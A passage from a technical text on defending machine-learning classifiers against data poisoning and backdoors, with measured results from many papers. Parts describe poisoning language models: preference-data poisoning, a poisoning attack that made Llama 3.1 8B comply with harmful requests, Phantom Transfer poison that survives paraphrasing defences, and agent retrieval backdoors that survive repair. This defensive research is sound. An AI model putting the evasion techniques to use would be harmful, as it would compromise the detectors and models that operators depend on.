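An attacker who knows how a defender screens data can design poison to pass. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed poison to pass five filters, including ones based on nearest neighbours, training loss and distance from the average record. With 3% poison, they raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%. One technique was to place poisoned records close together, so that each had near neighbours and did not look like an outlier. The older attacks they tried, which ignored the filters, failed.

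This was close to a worst case because the simulated attacker knew the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set. The attacker also aimed to cause as many errors as possible, which an operator would probably notice.

Defenders can reply that a filter still limits the attacker's choices, so an attack that passes must be weaker or harder to carry out. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated how much damage an attacker can do after a defender removes outliers. Some datasets were well protected, but on a collection of film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data could still raise the error rate from 12% to 23%. The stronger attacks of 2018 raised it to 29%.

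The October 2026 figures make it possible to test this reply on malware. With malware-like carriers on the older dataset, the most effective trigger succeeded 98.9% of the time, but the Isolation Forest found nearly all its marked files. A trigger using values near the top of each feature's range succeeded 93.7% of the time, and the filter found 6.3% of its files. When the attacker avoided the filter completely, success fell to 86.9%. On the newer dataset, switching to a trigger with only a tenth of its files found lowered success from 99.1% to 98.9%. About 1,865 of the 2,080 marked files would have stayed in the training set, probably enough to keep the backdoor working, although the researchers didn't retrain the model to check.

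A well-informed attacker who can choose the carriers can hide from this filter with very little loss of success. The loss is much larger when the attacker can't choose them. With random carriers on the older dataset, switching from rare values to the combination that fits real files lowered success from 77.7% to 46.9%. Screening also stops attackers who don't know about it or don't adapt, and may be worth running for that reason alone.

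The reply holds up better for label flipping. Dey and Islam simulated an attacker who relabelled only the dogs that their checks wouldn't flag. Their results imply that this attack would have succeeded less than 30% of the time even without screening, compared with 94.7% for an attacker who ignored the checks. Under the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could flip 579 labels without triggering the check based on class averages, but only five without triggering the neighbour check, even though the neighbour check had done worse against attackers who weren't trying to avoid it. Dey and Islam's attacker adapted only the choice of labels to flip, so one who redesigned the rest of the attack might do better.

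## Training so that a few records cannot decide the verdict

A well-informed attacker can get poisoned records past most filters. Some defences are therefore designed on the assumption that poison will reach the data, and they limit how much a few records can change the model. The simplest way is to limit what each contributor can add.

### Limiting each contributor

The address block with 40 malicious and 2 benign reports scores 41/44, or about 0.93. One account can bring the score below 0.5 by submitting 39 false "benign" reports. If the gateway counts at most five benign reports from any one source, that account can lower the score only to 41/49, or about 0.84.

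An attacker can defeat this cap with more accounts. The number needed is the number of false reports divided by the cap, rounded up.

| Rule the gateway follows | False reports needed | Accounts needed, cap of 5 | Accounts needed, cap of 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Block at 0.9 or above | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Block at 0.5 or above | 39 | 8 | 39 |
| Skip further checks only below 0.15 | 230 | 46 | 230 |

A cap of five reports per account doesn't help a gateway that blocks only at 0.9 or above, because a score of 0.84 is already below that threshold. It also doesn't protect the score of a newly rented address block with three reports marking it as malicious, because five reports from one account lower that score from 0.8 to 0.4. A defender should work out how much a single account could change the score of the address with the fewest reports, and will often end up with a cap of one.

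If a working account cost $2, the attacker would pay $16 for the eight accounts in the middle row, or $78 for 39. The same accounts can then vote for the next block, so the gateway also needs to limit how many reports an account can make in total. Spammers who hijack mailboxes may already have plenty of accounts. A cap works much better when it applies to something expensive to duplicate, such as a paying customer or a partner company under contract.

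Capping malicious reports as well can help the attacker. If all 40 malicious reports came from one partner company, the gateway would count only five of them, and the block would score 6/9, or about 0.67. One hostile account could then lower the score to 6/14, or about 0.43. But leaving malicious reports uncapped lets anyone flood the gateway with false warnings about a harmless block.

### Voting among separately trained models

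A defender can also cap each record's influence on a trained model. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into *k* parts by a fixed rule, train a separate model on each part, and take the majority vote. The rule turns each record's content into a number and assigns the record to a part by the remainder after dividing that number by *k*. For images, they used the sum of the pixel values.

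The rule that assigns each record to a part must not depend on any other record. If the software assigned records in order of arrival, one extra record would move all the later ones to different parts and could change every model. Training must also produce the same model every time from the same data, so Levine and Feizi sort the records and fix the random seed.

An inserted record joins only one part. The other *k* − 1 parts are unchanged, so they produce the same models, which vote the same way. Inserting *r* records can therefore change at most *r* votes. Each change can at most move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The verdict is safe as long as 2*r* is smaller than the lead.

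Suppose 50 models vote 38 to 12 for "malicious". Twelve poisoned records can at worst change the count to 26 to 24, which leaves the verdict the same. A thirteenth could produce a tie, so the software should treat ties as malicious. The verdict is then guaranteed to withstand 13 poisoned records.

Removing a record also changes at most one vote, so a defender who suspects the training set is already poisoned can conclude from a vote of 38 to 12 that 12 or fewer inserted records did not decide the result. Altering a file counts as removing one record and inserting another, possibly in a different part, so a guarantee against 12 insertions covers only six alterations. Flipping a label changes at most one vote if the rule ignores labels when it assigns records.

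### The ceiling, and what it costs to raise it

Even if all 50 models agree, 25 changed votes produce a tie. The guarantee can never cover more inserted files than half the number of models, so it does not cover the 6,000 marked files in the EMBER experiments. An attacker could put 120 of them in each part of the training data. A guarantee against 6,000 inserted files would require at least 12,000 models, each trained on about 50 of the 600,000 files.

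Models trained on so little data classify poorly. Levine and Feizi measured the loss of accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals in the training data after which at least half of the test images are still guaranteed to get the right label.

| Images | Models | Training images per model | One model's average accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
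|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Objects | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Objects | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Objects | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On the harder images, adding models made both the accuracy and the guarantee worse, because weak models disagree, which shrinks the lead. If the attacker can change only labels, the models can share features learned from all the images without their labels. With these shared features, 1,000 models classified 89.0% of the objects correctly, and the classifications of half the test images withstood 392 flipped labels.

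*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each record in several models. Such improvements probably have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate predictions need *n* clean examples, a training set of *N* can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones, give or take a constant factor. A detector that needs 1,000 examples could then tolerate roughly 600 poisoned files in a set of 600,000. If the conjecture is right, partition voting is already close to the best possible defence, and improving it means finding models that learn from fewer examples.

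The ceiling also depends on assuming that one poisoned record can change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many flipped labels each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote eight to two for "malicious" and ties count as malicious. The attacker has to change four votes, so the ordinary guarantee, which assumes one flip per vote, covers three flips. If changing each vote takes at least 40 flips, the attacker needs at least 160, and the guarantee rises to 159. For the median CIFAR-10 test image, ten models analysed this way withstood up to 26.5% more flips than 1,000 models did.

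That result covers flipped labels but not inserted files, so it doesn't help against clean-label poison. The calculation is exact only for a theoretical network of infinite width, and the bounds for real networks are looser. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to certify a single model trained in the ordinary way. Mixed-integer programming can be very slow, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that an earlier method based on it was practical only for a few hundred training records.

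A defender can also tolerate more poisoned files by assigning files to parts by contributor instead of by content, so that everything from one contributor goes into the same part. By the same proof, each contributor can then change at most one vote. An attacker who uploads 6,000 marked files from ten accounts could change at most ten of the 50 votes. Like any cap, this is weaker against an attacker with more accounts, and 50 accounts might reach all 50 models. It also works badly when one honest feed supplies half the data, because a single model would receive that entire half.

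### Results on malware

Partition voting protects the verdict on a fixed file, but a backdoor attacker also changes the file by adding the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee covers backdoors only if the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) addresses this by trying to prove, for each model, that no small change to the file would alter its vote. It counts any model without such a proof as a vote for the other verdict.

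The PECAN paper tested its method on EMBER, with a three-feature trigger in 0.1% of the 600,000 training files. The files were split among 3,000 models, so each trained on about 200. PECAN and ordinary partition voting gave a verdict only when they could guarantee it against that amount of poisoning. These figures come from the paper's 2024 revision.

| Defence | Marked malware accepted | Marked malware given no verdict | Ordinary files classified correctly | Ordinary files given no verdict |
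|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 67.2% | | 98.4% | |
| Isolation Forest before training | 28.7% | | 94.2% | |
| Partition voting | 33.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% | 5.2% |
| PECAN | 2.2% | 68.4% | 42.4% | 56.4% |
| PECAN, made to answer every time | 25.5% | | 89.2% | |
| Splitting the features instead of the files | 0.7% | 65.0% | 76.4% | 23.4% |

PECAN let very little marked malware through, but it gave no verdict on more than half of ordinary files. A company would need a second detector for those files, and an attacker might overload that detector. When Zhang and colleagues made PECAN give a verdict on every file, it did about as well as an Isolation Forest, given the variation between runs, and was less accurate on ordinary files.

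The 33.9% for partition voting is consistent with the guarantee. The poisoned files amounted to 600 alterations, or 1,200 insertions and removals, so a guaranteed verdict needed a lead of at least 2,400 votes, such as 2,700 to 300. At most 600 of the models could have trained on a marked file, so at least 2,100 models that had never seen one must have voted to accept the malware. The attack succeeded through evasion. Models trained on 200 files each were so weak that the trigger fooled them without any poisoning.

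Splitting the features gives each model only some of the measurements, so a three-feature trigger can affect only a few models. This method had the best results in the table against marked malware and was much more useful than PECAN on ordinary files. But according to Zhang and colleagues, it can't defend against changed labels or inserted files, and someone who uploads samples to a shared scanning service is inserting files.

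### Rare malware families

If a malware family's 50 samples are divided among 50 models, each model gets one on average, and about 18 get none. With 3,000 models, at least 2,950 get none. If those models vote "benign" and the other 50 vote "malicious", the system accepts the malware and certifies that verdict against more than 1,400 poisoned records. The certificate shows that the verdict is stable, not that it is right. Certified accuracy counts only verdicts that are both, so it is a better measure, but a defender should calculate it separately for rare families.

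*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) describes the same problem in networks of linked records. Labels and links are scarce, so when an attacker can poison both, the data can support only about ten parts. That leaves almost no guarantee against even one poisoned label or link.

Any method that stops 12 false records from changing a verdict also stops 12 true ones. If new ransomware appears and the 50 models vote 38 to 12 that it is benign, analysts can't change that verdict by adding 12 correctly labelled samples to the training data.

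A partial remedy is to give every model the same set of samples that the company's own analysts have verified, including samples from the rare families. The proof still applies to the rest of the training data as long as attackers can't write to the verified set, which therefore becomes the most valuable target in the system.

### Proven bounds and test results

A guarantee against 12 records covers every possible attack of that size, including ones nobody has thought of. An attack with 13 records may still fail, because the proof assumes that each poisoned record changes a whole model's vote, and one record among 12,000 will rarely do that.

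*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) measured how large the difference can be. The researchers altered 10% of the data used to teach a language model which answers people prefer, to make it bring up a chosen name or topic. Across six tests, the attack succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against a single model and at most 3% against a vote among 20 models. By the argument above, a vote among 20 can never be guaranteed to withstand more than ten poisoned records, far fewer than the attack used.

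Splitting the data left about 10% poison in each part, but each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples. If backdoors depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, that could explain the result. The same might happen with 6,000 marked files split among 50 malware models, since each would see only 120. Partition voting is therefore worth testing against attacks larger than its guarantee covers.

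A test result, however, applies only to the attack tested. An attacker who knows about the vote can choose files so that the marked ones land where they do the most damage, or use a trigger that needs fewer marked files. Either tactic could raise the 3% but would not change the guarantee.

### Ignoring the records that fit worst

Trimming discards the most extreme values before averaging the rest. Suppose eight honest threat feeds rate an address's risk at 80, 82, 84, 86, 88, 90, 92 and 94 out of 100, and a corrupted ninth rates it at 0. The average of all nine is about 77. Dropping the highest and lowest ratings raises the average to 86, close to the honest average of 87. If a defender drops *t* ratings from each end and no more than *t* are false, the result always lies between the lowest and highest honest ratings.

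Trimming can also remove a correct warning. If one feed detects a new threat and rates the address at 95 while the others rate it at 5, the defender discards the 95. Dropping only the lowest ratings avoids this, though it makes false alarms more likely.

Trimmed training applies the idea to a model. The defender trains the model, discards the records with the highest loss, retrains, and repeats. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes both this kind of record selection and partition voting as defences that act during training. Some record-selection methods come with proofs. Levine and Feizi describe a 2019 algorithm that provably produces a model close to the one clean data would have produced. The proof depends on assumptions about how the clean data are distributed, and it does not guarantee the verdict on any particular file.

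Scattered label flips are the easiest poison for trimmed training to remove. In the earlier SVM example, a malicious file with a score of 3 had a loss of 4 under its flipped label, so it would be among the first files removed. Clean-label poison is harder to remove because a marked file's loss falls to zero once the model has learned the trigger, so the defender has to discard the file before then.

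Rare families are at risk from trimming too. If an attacker relabels 40 of a family's 50 samples as benign, the ten correctly labeled samples fit worst, and trimming would remove them. Even without an attack, discarding 12,000 records could eliminate 240 families of 50 samples each. A defender should check which families lost records before using the model trained on the remaining data.

### Training with added noise

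Differential privacy, which researchers developed to keep a model from revealing personal data, also limits the influence of each record. During training, the software caps how far any one record can move the model at each step and then adds random noise. In the strictest version, a number ε measures the remaining influence. If an outcome has probability *p* after training on clean data, its probability after an attacker inserts *r* records is at most

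*e*^(*r*ε) × *p*.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and a model trained on clean data would have a 1% chance of accepting a certain piece of malware. With ten poisoned records, the chance is at most 2.7%. With 47, the upper bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. A smaller ε protects against more poisoned records but requires more noise, which usually lowers accuracy. The same limit applies to honest records, so the model may barely learn from fifty samples of a rare malware family.

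The guarantee also assumes that the attacker leaves the malware unchanged. In the earlier paper *BagFlip* (2022), Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni say that differential privacy can't handle backdoors and that its guarantees against other poisoning are ineffective. Their method trains 1,000 models on small random samples of the data and changes some of the values at random. The table gives certified accuracy on EMBER when the attacker can alter the contents of training files in any way but can't alter their labels.

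| Training files poisoned | Samples of 300 files, no noise | Samples of 280 files, no noise | Samples of 300 files, 5% of values changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 82.7% | 79.1% | 79.2% |
| 0.05% | 76.3% | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| 0.10% | 72.9% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| 0.15% | 61.8% | 68.5% | 62.0% |
| 0.20% | 0% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| 0.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The noise clearly helped at 0.20% poison, or 1,200 files, but slightly smaller samples without noise did better at 0.15%. With no attack, both methods classified about 79% of files correctly, compared with 98% for the undefended network in the PECAN tests. Most companies would probably not accept that drop in accuracy for protection against 0.20% poison, especially as BagFlip's guarantee against backdoors on EMBER was close to zero.

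### Rewriting text before training

The available proof is much weaker for defences that rewrite training text with a language model. Halloran and Bhatt prove that the rewriting model is more likely to produce harmless text if it is also given known harmless examples. The proof doesn't establish how likely harmless text is, so it gives no limit on the damage from a given number of poisoned records.

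In tests, backdoor attacks succeeded about 31% of the time on average after rewriting with harmless examples, compared with about 40% after rewriting without them. Another test used an attack with no trigger, in which 2% of 5,000 training examples were malicious. After this attack, one model, Llama 3.1 8B, complied with 72% of harmful requests, up from 2%. Rewriting with harmless examples reduced this to 33%, while simple paraphrasing had no effect. Rewriting with harmless examples did not lower any model's average score on seven ordinary language tests, but two of the methods that don't use harmless examples slightly lowered one model's score.

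An attacker can also design poison to survive rewording. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that got past 11 defences applied to the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The paper reports that a defender can't filter out the poison even when told exactly how the attacker inserted it.

Halloran and Bhatt tested chat models, which are meant to train on harmless text. A phishing detector also needs malicious examples that still look malicious. A rewriter might remove the false urgency or the misspelt company name from a phishing message, so that it reads like ordinary business mail but is still labelled "malicious". This would most harm the detection of rare kinds of phishing, because the detector has few other examples of them. A defender could instead rewrite only the messages labelled "benign", where an attacker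 would hide a trigger meant to get phishing accepted. But the detector might then learn to treat the rewriter's style as a sign of safety, and an attacker could imitate that style by running phishing messages through a similar model.

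## Testing a trained detector for poisoning and repairing it

Some poison will get past filters and robust training, so a defender also has to test each new model before putting it into service. Most teams set aside part of their data, perhaps a fifth, and measure accuracy on it, but this doesn't help much against poisoning. If an attacker has added malware with a trigger to the data and labelled it "benign", about a fifth of it ends up in the test set. Because of the false labels, the test counts a backdoored detector as correct when it accepts those files and a clean detector as wrong when it catches them. In clean-label poisoning, both detectors pass, because the test set contains no malware with the trigger.

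### Known threats and changed verdicts

A better test uses a protected set of threats that the company's own analysts have confirmed, for example during past incidents. The set should never pass through the feeds, scripts and labelling services that supply the training data, and only a few people should be able to change it. Engineers shouldn't train on it, because the detector could then memorise the answers.

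Inspecting samples by eye is a weak way to confirm that they are clean, and a record of where each one came from is more reliable. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of images that an attacker had subtly altered without changing the labels. In the same study, one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made a detection method perform worse than guessing.

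The set needs enough samples of each malware family. If a retrained detector has started to accept a share *p* of a family, the chance that at least one of *n* samples reveals this is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If label flipping has made the detector accept 80% of a family, testing three samples from that family has a 99% chance of revealing the problem. If the detector accepts only 10%, testing three samples has a 27% chance, and the defender needs 29 samples for a 95% chance.

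Detectors also miss malware for ordinary reasons, so one miss is weak evidence of poisoning. Comparing the old and new versions' verdicts on the same files is more informative. Suppose the old version catches 49,000 of 50,000 known threats and the retrained one catches 49,200. That gain of 200 could combine 500 new detections with 300 new misses. If 240 of those misses belong to one malware family, someone should check what has entered the training data for that family since the last update. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed shows how many verdicts change by chance. To catch gradual poisoning, the comparison should also include a version several months old.

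Neither test will find a backdoor unless some of the known threats happen to carry the trigger. Otherwise, the defender has to alter known threats and look for a change that makes the detector accept many of them.

### Changing one measurement at a time

Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, developed a search of this kind for network traffic. They trained a neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with more than 80 measurements per connection, and planted backdoors by poisoning 0.0005% to 1% of the training data.

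Their main finding is that poisoning 0.001% of the training data is enough, or 100 records in a training set of ten million. The success rate depends on the trigger and the attack. In one series of tests with brute-force attacks, such as repeated password guessing, the backdoor succeeded 28% of the time at 0.001%, 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%. Triggers based on the time between packets generally needed the least poison. Ariffin and colleagues point out that these triggers are also realistic, since an attacker can control when packets are sent. Triggers based on packet rates were weaker, but a combination of two packet rates worked almost every time, even at the lowest poison rates tested. For another pair of measurements, the researchers report that accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed at about 97%.

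The search takes a sample of malicious connections and changes one measurement at a time, leaving the rest alone. It tries three kinds of change:

- adding the same amount to the measurement in every connection;
- replacing it with one fixed value;
- replacing it with values taken from real benign connections.

For each measurement, the search records the smallest change that makes the detector accept a set share of the attacks, such as 80%. Changing one measurement at a time avoids having to balance dozens with different scales and meanings. The researchers found that Neural Cleanse, which looks for triggers in image classifiers, didn't work on network traffic without substantial modification.

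### Why the search needs a reference model

A clean detector can also be very sensitive to some measurements. If password-guessing connections have a characteristic rhythm, changing it may hide them even from a clean detector. In one test, the backdoor used the rate of reply packets, but the search ranked that measurement only 21st. Fooling the detector by changing that rate took a shift of 4.0 on the normalised scale, compared with 0.48 for the top-ranked measurement, which was unrelated to the backdoor.

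Spelter and colleagues therefore train a second network of the same design to imitate normal behaviour on a small subset of data that the defender has vetted. They run the search on both networks and compare the results. For each measurement, let *a* be the difference in the smallest change needed and *b* the difference in the highest attack success rate, each divided by the largest such difference for any measurement. The measurement's score is

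(*a* + *b* + √(*a*² + *b*²)) / 3.

With this comparison, the rate of reply packets moved from 21st place to first, with a score of 0.986. When the backdoor used the connection's duration, that measurement also came first, scoring 1.070 against 0.667 for the runner-up. When the backdoor used the total time between reply packets, that measurement scored 0.889 and came second, just behind the unpoisoned rate of reply packets at 0.914. A defender should therefore investigate several of the top measurements.

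The formula also gives at least one measurement a high score even if both networks are clean, because whichever has the largest difference in success rate gets a *b* of 1 and so scores at least 0.667. A defender can use the score to decide where to look, but not to show that a backdoor exists. Comparing two reference models trained on different vetted subsets would show how large the differences are when neither model has a backdoor.

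A search that changes one measurement at a time can also miss a trigger that works only when several measurements change together, or one that works only for a single malware family, like Jigsaw Puzzle's.

### Pruning the neurons behind a backdoor

Once the defender has a likely trigger, pruning can weaken the backdoor without the original training data. Spelter and colleagues compared how each neuron responds to inputs with and without the trigger, then disabled neurons in order of their contribution to the attack until its success rate had fallen far enough. They then trained the network a little further on clean data it hadn't seen. These results are for brute-force attacks.

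| Poison rate | Attack success before pruning | Attack success after pruning |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 1% |

Pruning nearly eliminated the backdoor in four of the five cases, and the researchers report that it preserved ordinary performance. In the fifth case, the attack still succeeded 26% of the time, so an attacker would need only a few tries. That case had the lowest poison rate at which the attack always succeeded before pruning, and the result may reflect something about that threshold or just an unlucky run. The researchers also propose using the trigger to find the poisoned records and retraining without them, but they report repair figures only for pruning. All the results come from one dataset and one type of network.

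### Following active paths

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs access to the model's internals and some data containing the trigger, but no clean dataset or retraining.

The method works on networks whose neurons output zero when their input is negative. When the detector classifies a connection, the neurons that output zero have no effect on the verdict. The researchers call the remaining chains of weights from the measurements to the verdict active paths. Together, these paths reduce the network to a sum in which each measurement is multiplied by a single coefficient. Each product is that measurement's contribution to the verdict on that connection.

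The defender calculates these contributions for all connections the detector accepts as benign and groups similar ones together. A backdoor should produce a separate group in which one or two measurements account for most of the verdict. The defender then finds the paths that this group uses often but other connections don't, and sets the weights at the start of those paths to zero.

The researchers tested this on a dataset of about 1.9 million simulated connections, roughly 3% of them malicious. The triggers used the packets' time-to-live, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. They put a trigger in 1% of the data. Half of that 1% was malicious traffic, which they relabelled as benign.

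| Trigger | Marked attacks caught, before repair | Marked attacks caught, after repair | Ordinary attacks caught, before repair | Ordinary attacks caught, after repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One measurement | 5.19% | 90.91% | 91.34% | 90.91% |
| Two measurements | 0% | 90.48% | 90.91% | 90.91% |

After the repair, the detector caught marked attacks about as often as ordinary ones, so almost nothing remained of the backdoor.

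This case was easy in some ways because the trigger used a value that never occurred in the original traffic, in a measurement that normally does little to distinguish malicious connections from safe ones. Removing weights tied to a measurement the detector relies on, such as packet timing, might do more damage. Of the marked connections that the detector accepted, 430 of 3,573 fell outside the suspicious group with the two-measurement trigger, compared with only three of 3,236 with the simpler trigger.

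The method can also miss small amounts of poison, because the researchers counted only paths that a group had used more than 50 times. A poison rate of 0.001% would mean about 19 connections in a dataset of this size, too few to reach that threshold. Høyheim and colleagues add that their method can't distinguish a backdoor from a detector that has learned to rely too heavily on one measurement, so an analyst has to decide which it is.

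### Repairing a malware classifier without knowing the trigger

A defender who has bought a trained model may have neither the training data nor an example of the trigger. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for repairing malware classifiers in this situation. The method needs access to the model's internals and a small set of clean files.

The method trains a new network on the clean files while making its internal activity match averages stored in the suspect model. It flags the neurons that change most during this training. The method then adds random noise to the suspect model and trains that model on the clean files. In every second round, the method pushes the flagged neurons in the opposite direction from normal training.

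The researchers tested it on the two malware backdoors described earlier, with poison rates from 0.5% to 5%. The clean files amounted to 10% of the training data.

| Backdoor | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any malware, Windows programs | 99% | 15–18% | 99% | 96.4–96.6% |
| One malware family, Android apps | 83–100% | 1–13% | 98.5–98.6% | 96.6–96.9% |

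Ordinary further training on the same clean files left the Windows backdoor working more than 99% of the time. The single-family backdoor was harder to detect than the general one but easier to remove, and the method also worked against it with 983 clean apps.

On Windows, however, a classifier trained on clean data also accepted up to 90% of malware with the same trigger, so most of the attack's original 99% success rate was evasion that didn't depend on poisoning. Reducing that rate to 15% therefore not only undid the poisoning but also made the classifier more likely to flag files in general, and Nguyen and colleagues say that the lost accuracy comes from additional false alarms. In a test set that is half benign, a loss of 2.4 percentage points would mean false alarms on nearly 5% more of the harmless files, which few companies would accept. At a poison rate of 0.5%, training the repaired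 Android classifier for longer raised its accuracy from 96.8% to 98.2%, but also raised the attack's success rate from 3.8% to 5.7%.

### Repaired models can relearn a backdoor

A backdoor can remain in a model even after a repair has brought the attack success rate down to a low level. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired backdoored image classifiers with several published methods, then trained them briefly on 1,000 images. Most of these images were clean, and those marked with the trigger numbered less than 1% of the marked images used in the original attack, or fewer than 50 on CIFAR-10. After five passes through the images, the attack success rate had risen by about 82 percentage points on average for a leading method that prunes neurons, and by about 85 for another that retunes the model. Clean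 classifiers given the same training didn't learn the backdoor.

The repair did last when the researchers trained the model on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. The attack success rate stayed low even after the extra poison. This method requires knowing the trigger, so searching for it is worthwhile even if the defender plans to retrain.

Some backdoors survive repair even when no new poison is added. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes such a backdoor in a model that finds documents for an AI agent. After the model was trained further on 27,500 clean examples, with or without pruning, the agent's answers still scored 23 to 30 points lower when the trigger was present. The researchers also planted a second backdoor and trained the model to forget it, hoping that the original would disappear too. The second backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to zero, but the original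 remained. Defenders who test a repair only on a backdoor they planted themselves could wrongly conclude that the attacker's backdoor is gone.

### Stopping updates and rolling back

If a detector misses a threat and poisoning may be the cause, the defender should first stop automatic updates to the model and its reference data. Otherwise new poison may undo the repair, and routine clean-up may delete the evidence. The defender should keep copies of the model, the training data, the lists and the exact input that got through.

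The next step is to restore a version from before the suspect data arrived. That data may have arrived long before anyone noticed a missed attack. If the company has archived its old models, it can run the missed file through each of them. If the May version catches the file and the June version accepts it, the data added between the two is the best place to start looking, although some of the poison may have arrived earlier. If every version accepts the file, evasion is more likely than poisoning.

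Restoring the model alone may not be enough. The defender also has to restore or check allowlists, reputation scores and any stored examples that the detector reuses when it retrains. An old version won't recognise the newest threats, so until the repair is finished, the defender can run the old version alongside the suspect one and hold anything that either flags.

### Tracing the records

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to trace one wrong verdict back to the training records that caused it. The software groups the records by how they influence the model, makes the model forget one group, and checks whether it has become less certain of the wrong verdict. It then sets aside the innocent groups, divides the rest again and repeats the process. In a test on images, the loss measured against the attacker's chosen answer, which rises as the model becomes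 less certain of that answer, started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the model forgot an innocent group and rose to 6.91 when it forgot a poisoned one.

On a backdoored malware classifier trained on EMBER, the software found 98.2% of the poisoned records in just under an hour, and 99.2% of the records it flagged were poisoned. Spectral signatures, a screening method that Shan and colleagues adapted for comparison, found only 15.1% of the poisoned records, and 98% of the records it flagged were clean. Knowing which input got past the classifier is a big advantage over screening data before an attack.

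Tracing requires the model, all its training data and the exact input. It finds only the poison behind the detector's verdict on that input, so a second, unrelated attack would remain. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that tracing works less well on unbalanced training data, which is common in security. A newer method, *Delta-Influence* (2024), can also start from a single affected input.

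If the company has recorded where its data came from, the defender may be able to link the traced records to one supplier or account, then examine everything else from that source. *UTrace* (2024) traces attacks directly to contributors, and its tests included malware data and up to four dishonest contributors out of ten. For a retrieval store, the search is much smaller because the defender can start with the documents retrieved for the wrong answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a language model to pick out the false ones, and reports accurate results with 5 to 40 planted texts per question.

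### Removing the poison and retraining

Retraining works only if the defender has removed enough of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) poisoned 1% of the training data for image classifiers, then retrained the classifiers without the poison they assumed a defender had found. Removing 80% of the poison did not eliminate the harm. On CIFAR-10, that would leave 100 of 500 poisoned images, which may be enough for a backdoor.

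The share of the poison that a defender has to find depends on how much the attacker added beyond the minimum needed. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, removing about half of 250 poisoned images lowered the success rate of an already weak attack from 30% to 10%. By contrast, finding 80% of the 6,000 marked files in the largest malware example would leave 1,200. In the earlier EMBER experiments, 1,500 marked files were enough to let through most malware with an eight-feature trigger.

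Defenders who know the trigger can add malware that carries it, labelled "malicious", as well as deleting records. This draws on the only lasting repair that Min and colleagues tested. In the simple model of a backdoor given earlier, 250 harmless files with the trigger gave it 71% of its full weight when no malware carried it. Adding 1,000 of these malicious files would reduce that to about 19%, even if the defender had found none of the 250. Where an attacker has changed labels, correcting them keeps more data than deleting the records, but Høyheim and colleagues note that relabelling by hand is slow.

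The retrained detector then has to pass the same tests as before and new ones that use the recovered trigger. A model trained only on vetted data serves as the baseline.

### Checking what got through

Repairing the detector doesn't remove the malware it has already accepted. The company should rescan files and messages from the whole time the poisoned version was in use, starting with those that carry the trigger and those on which the poisoned and repaired versions disagree. This is possible only if the company still has the files and messages, or at least their measurements. If any of the accepted malware ran, the affected computers need a full investigation, because deleting the original file won't undo what the malware did.

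The poisoned detector's verdicts may also have created allowlist entries, improved the reputation of malicious addresses or supplied "benign" labels for new training data. The defender has to undo these effects before restarting automatic updates.

### Pruning or retraining

Retraining is usually better when a company has its training data and can identify most of the poison, because the retrained model never learns from the removed records. It is also the practical choice for detectors built from decision trees, which include many malware classifiers, because the pruning methods described here work only on neural networks.

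Pruning makes more sense when the company bought the model and has no training data, or when it needs a temporary fix because retraining would take too long. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), quick adjustments to a model trained on flipped labels took about 10 to 20 seconds, compared with more than 15 minutes for retraining, but none of them completely removed the damage.

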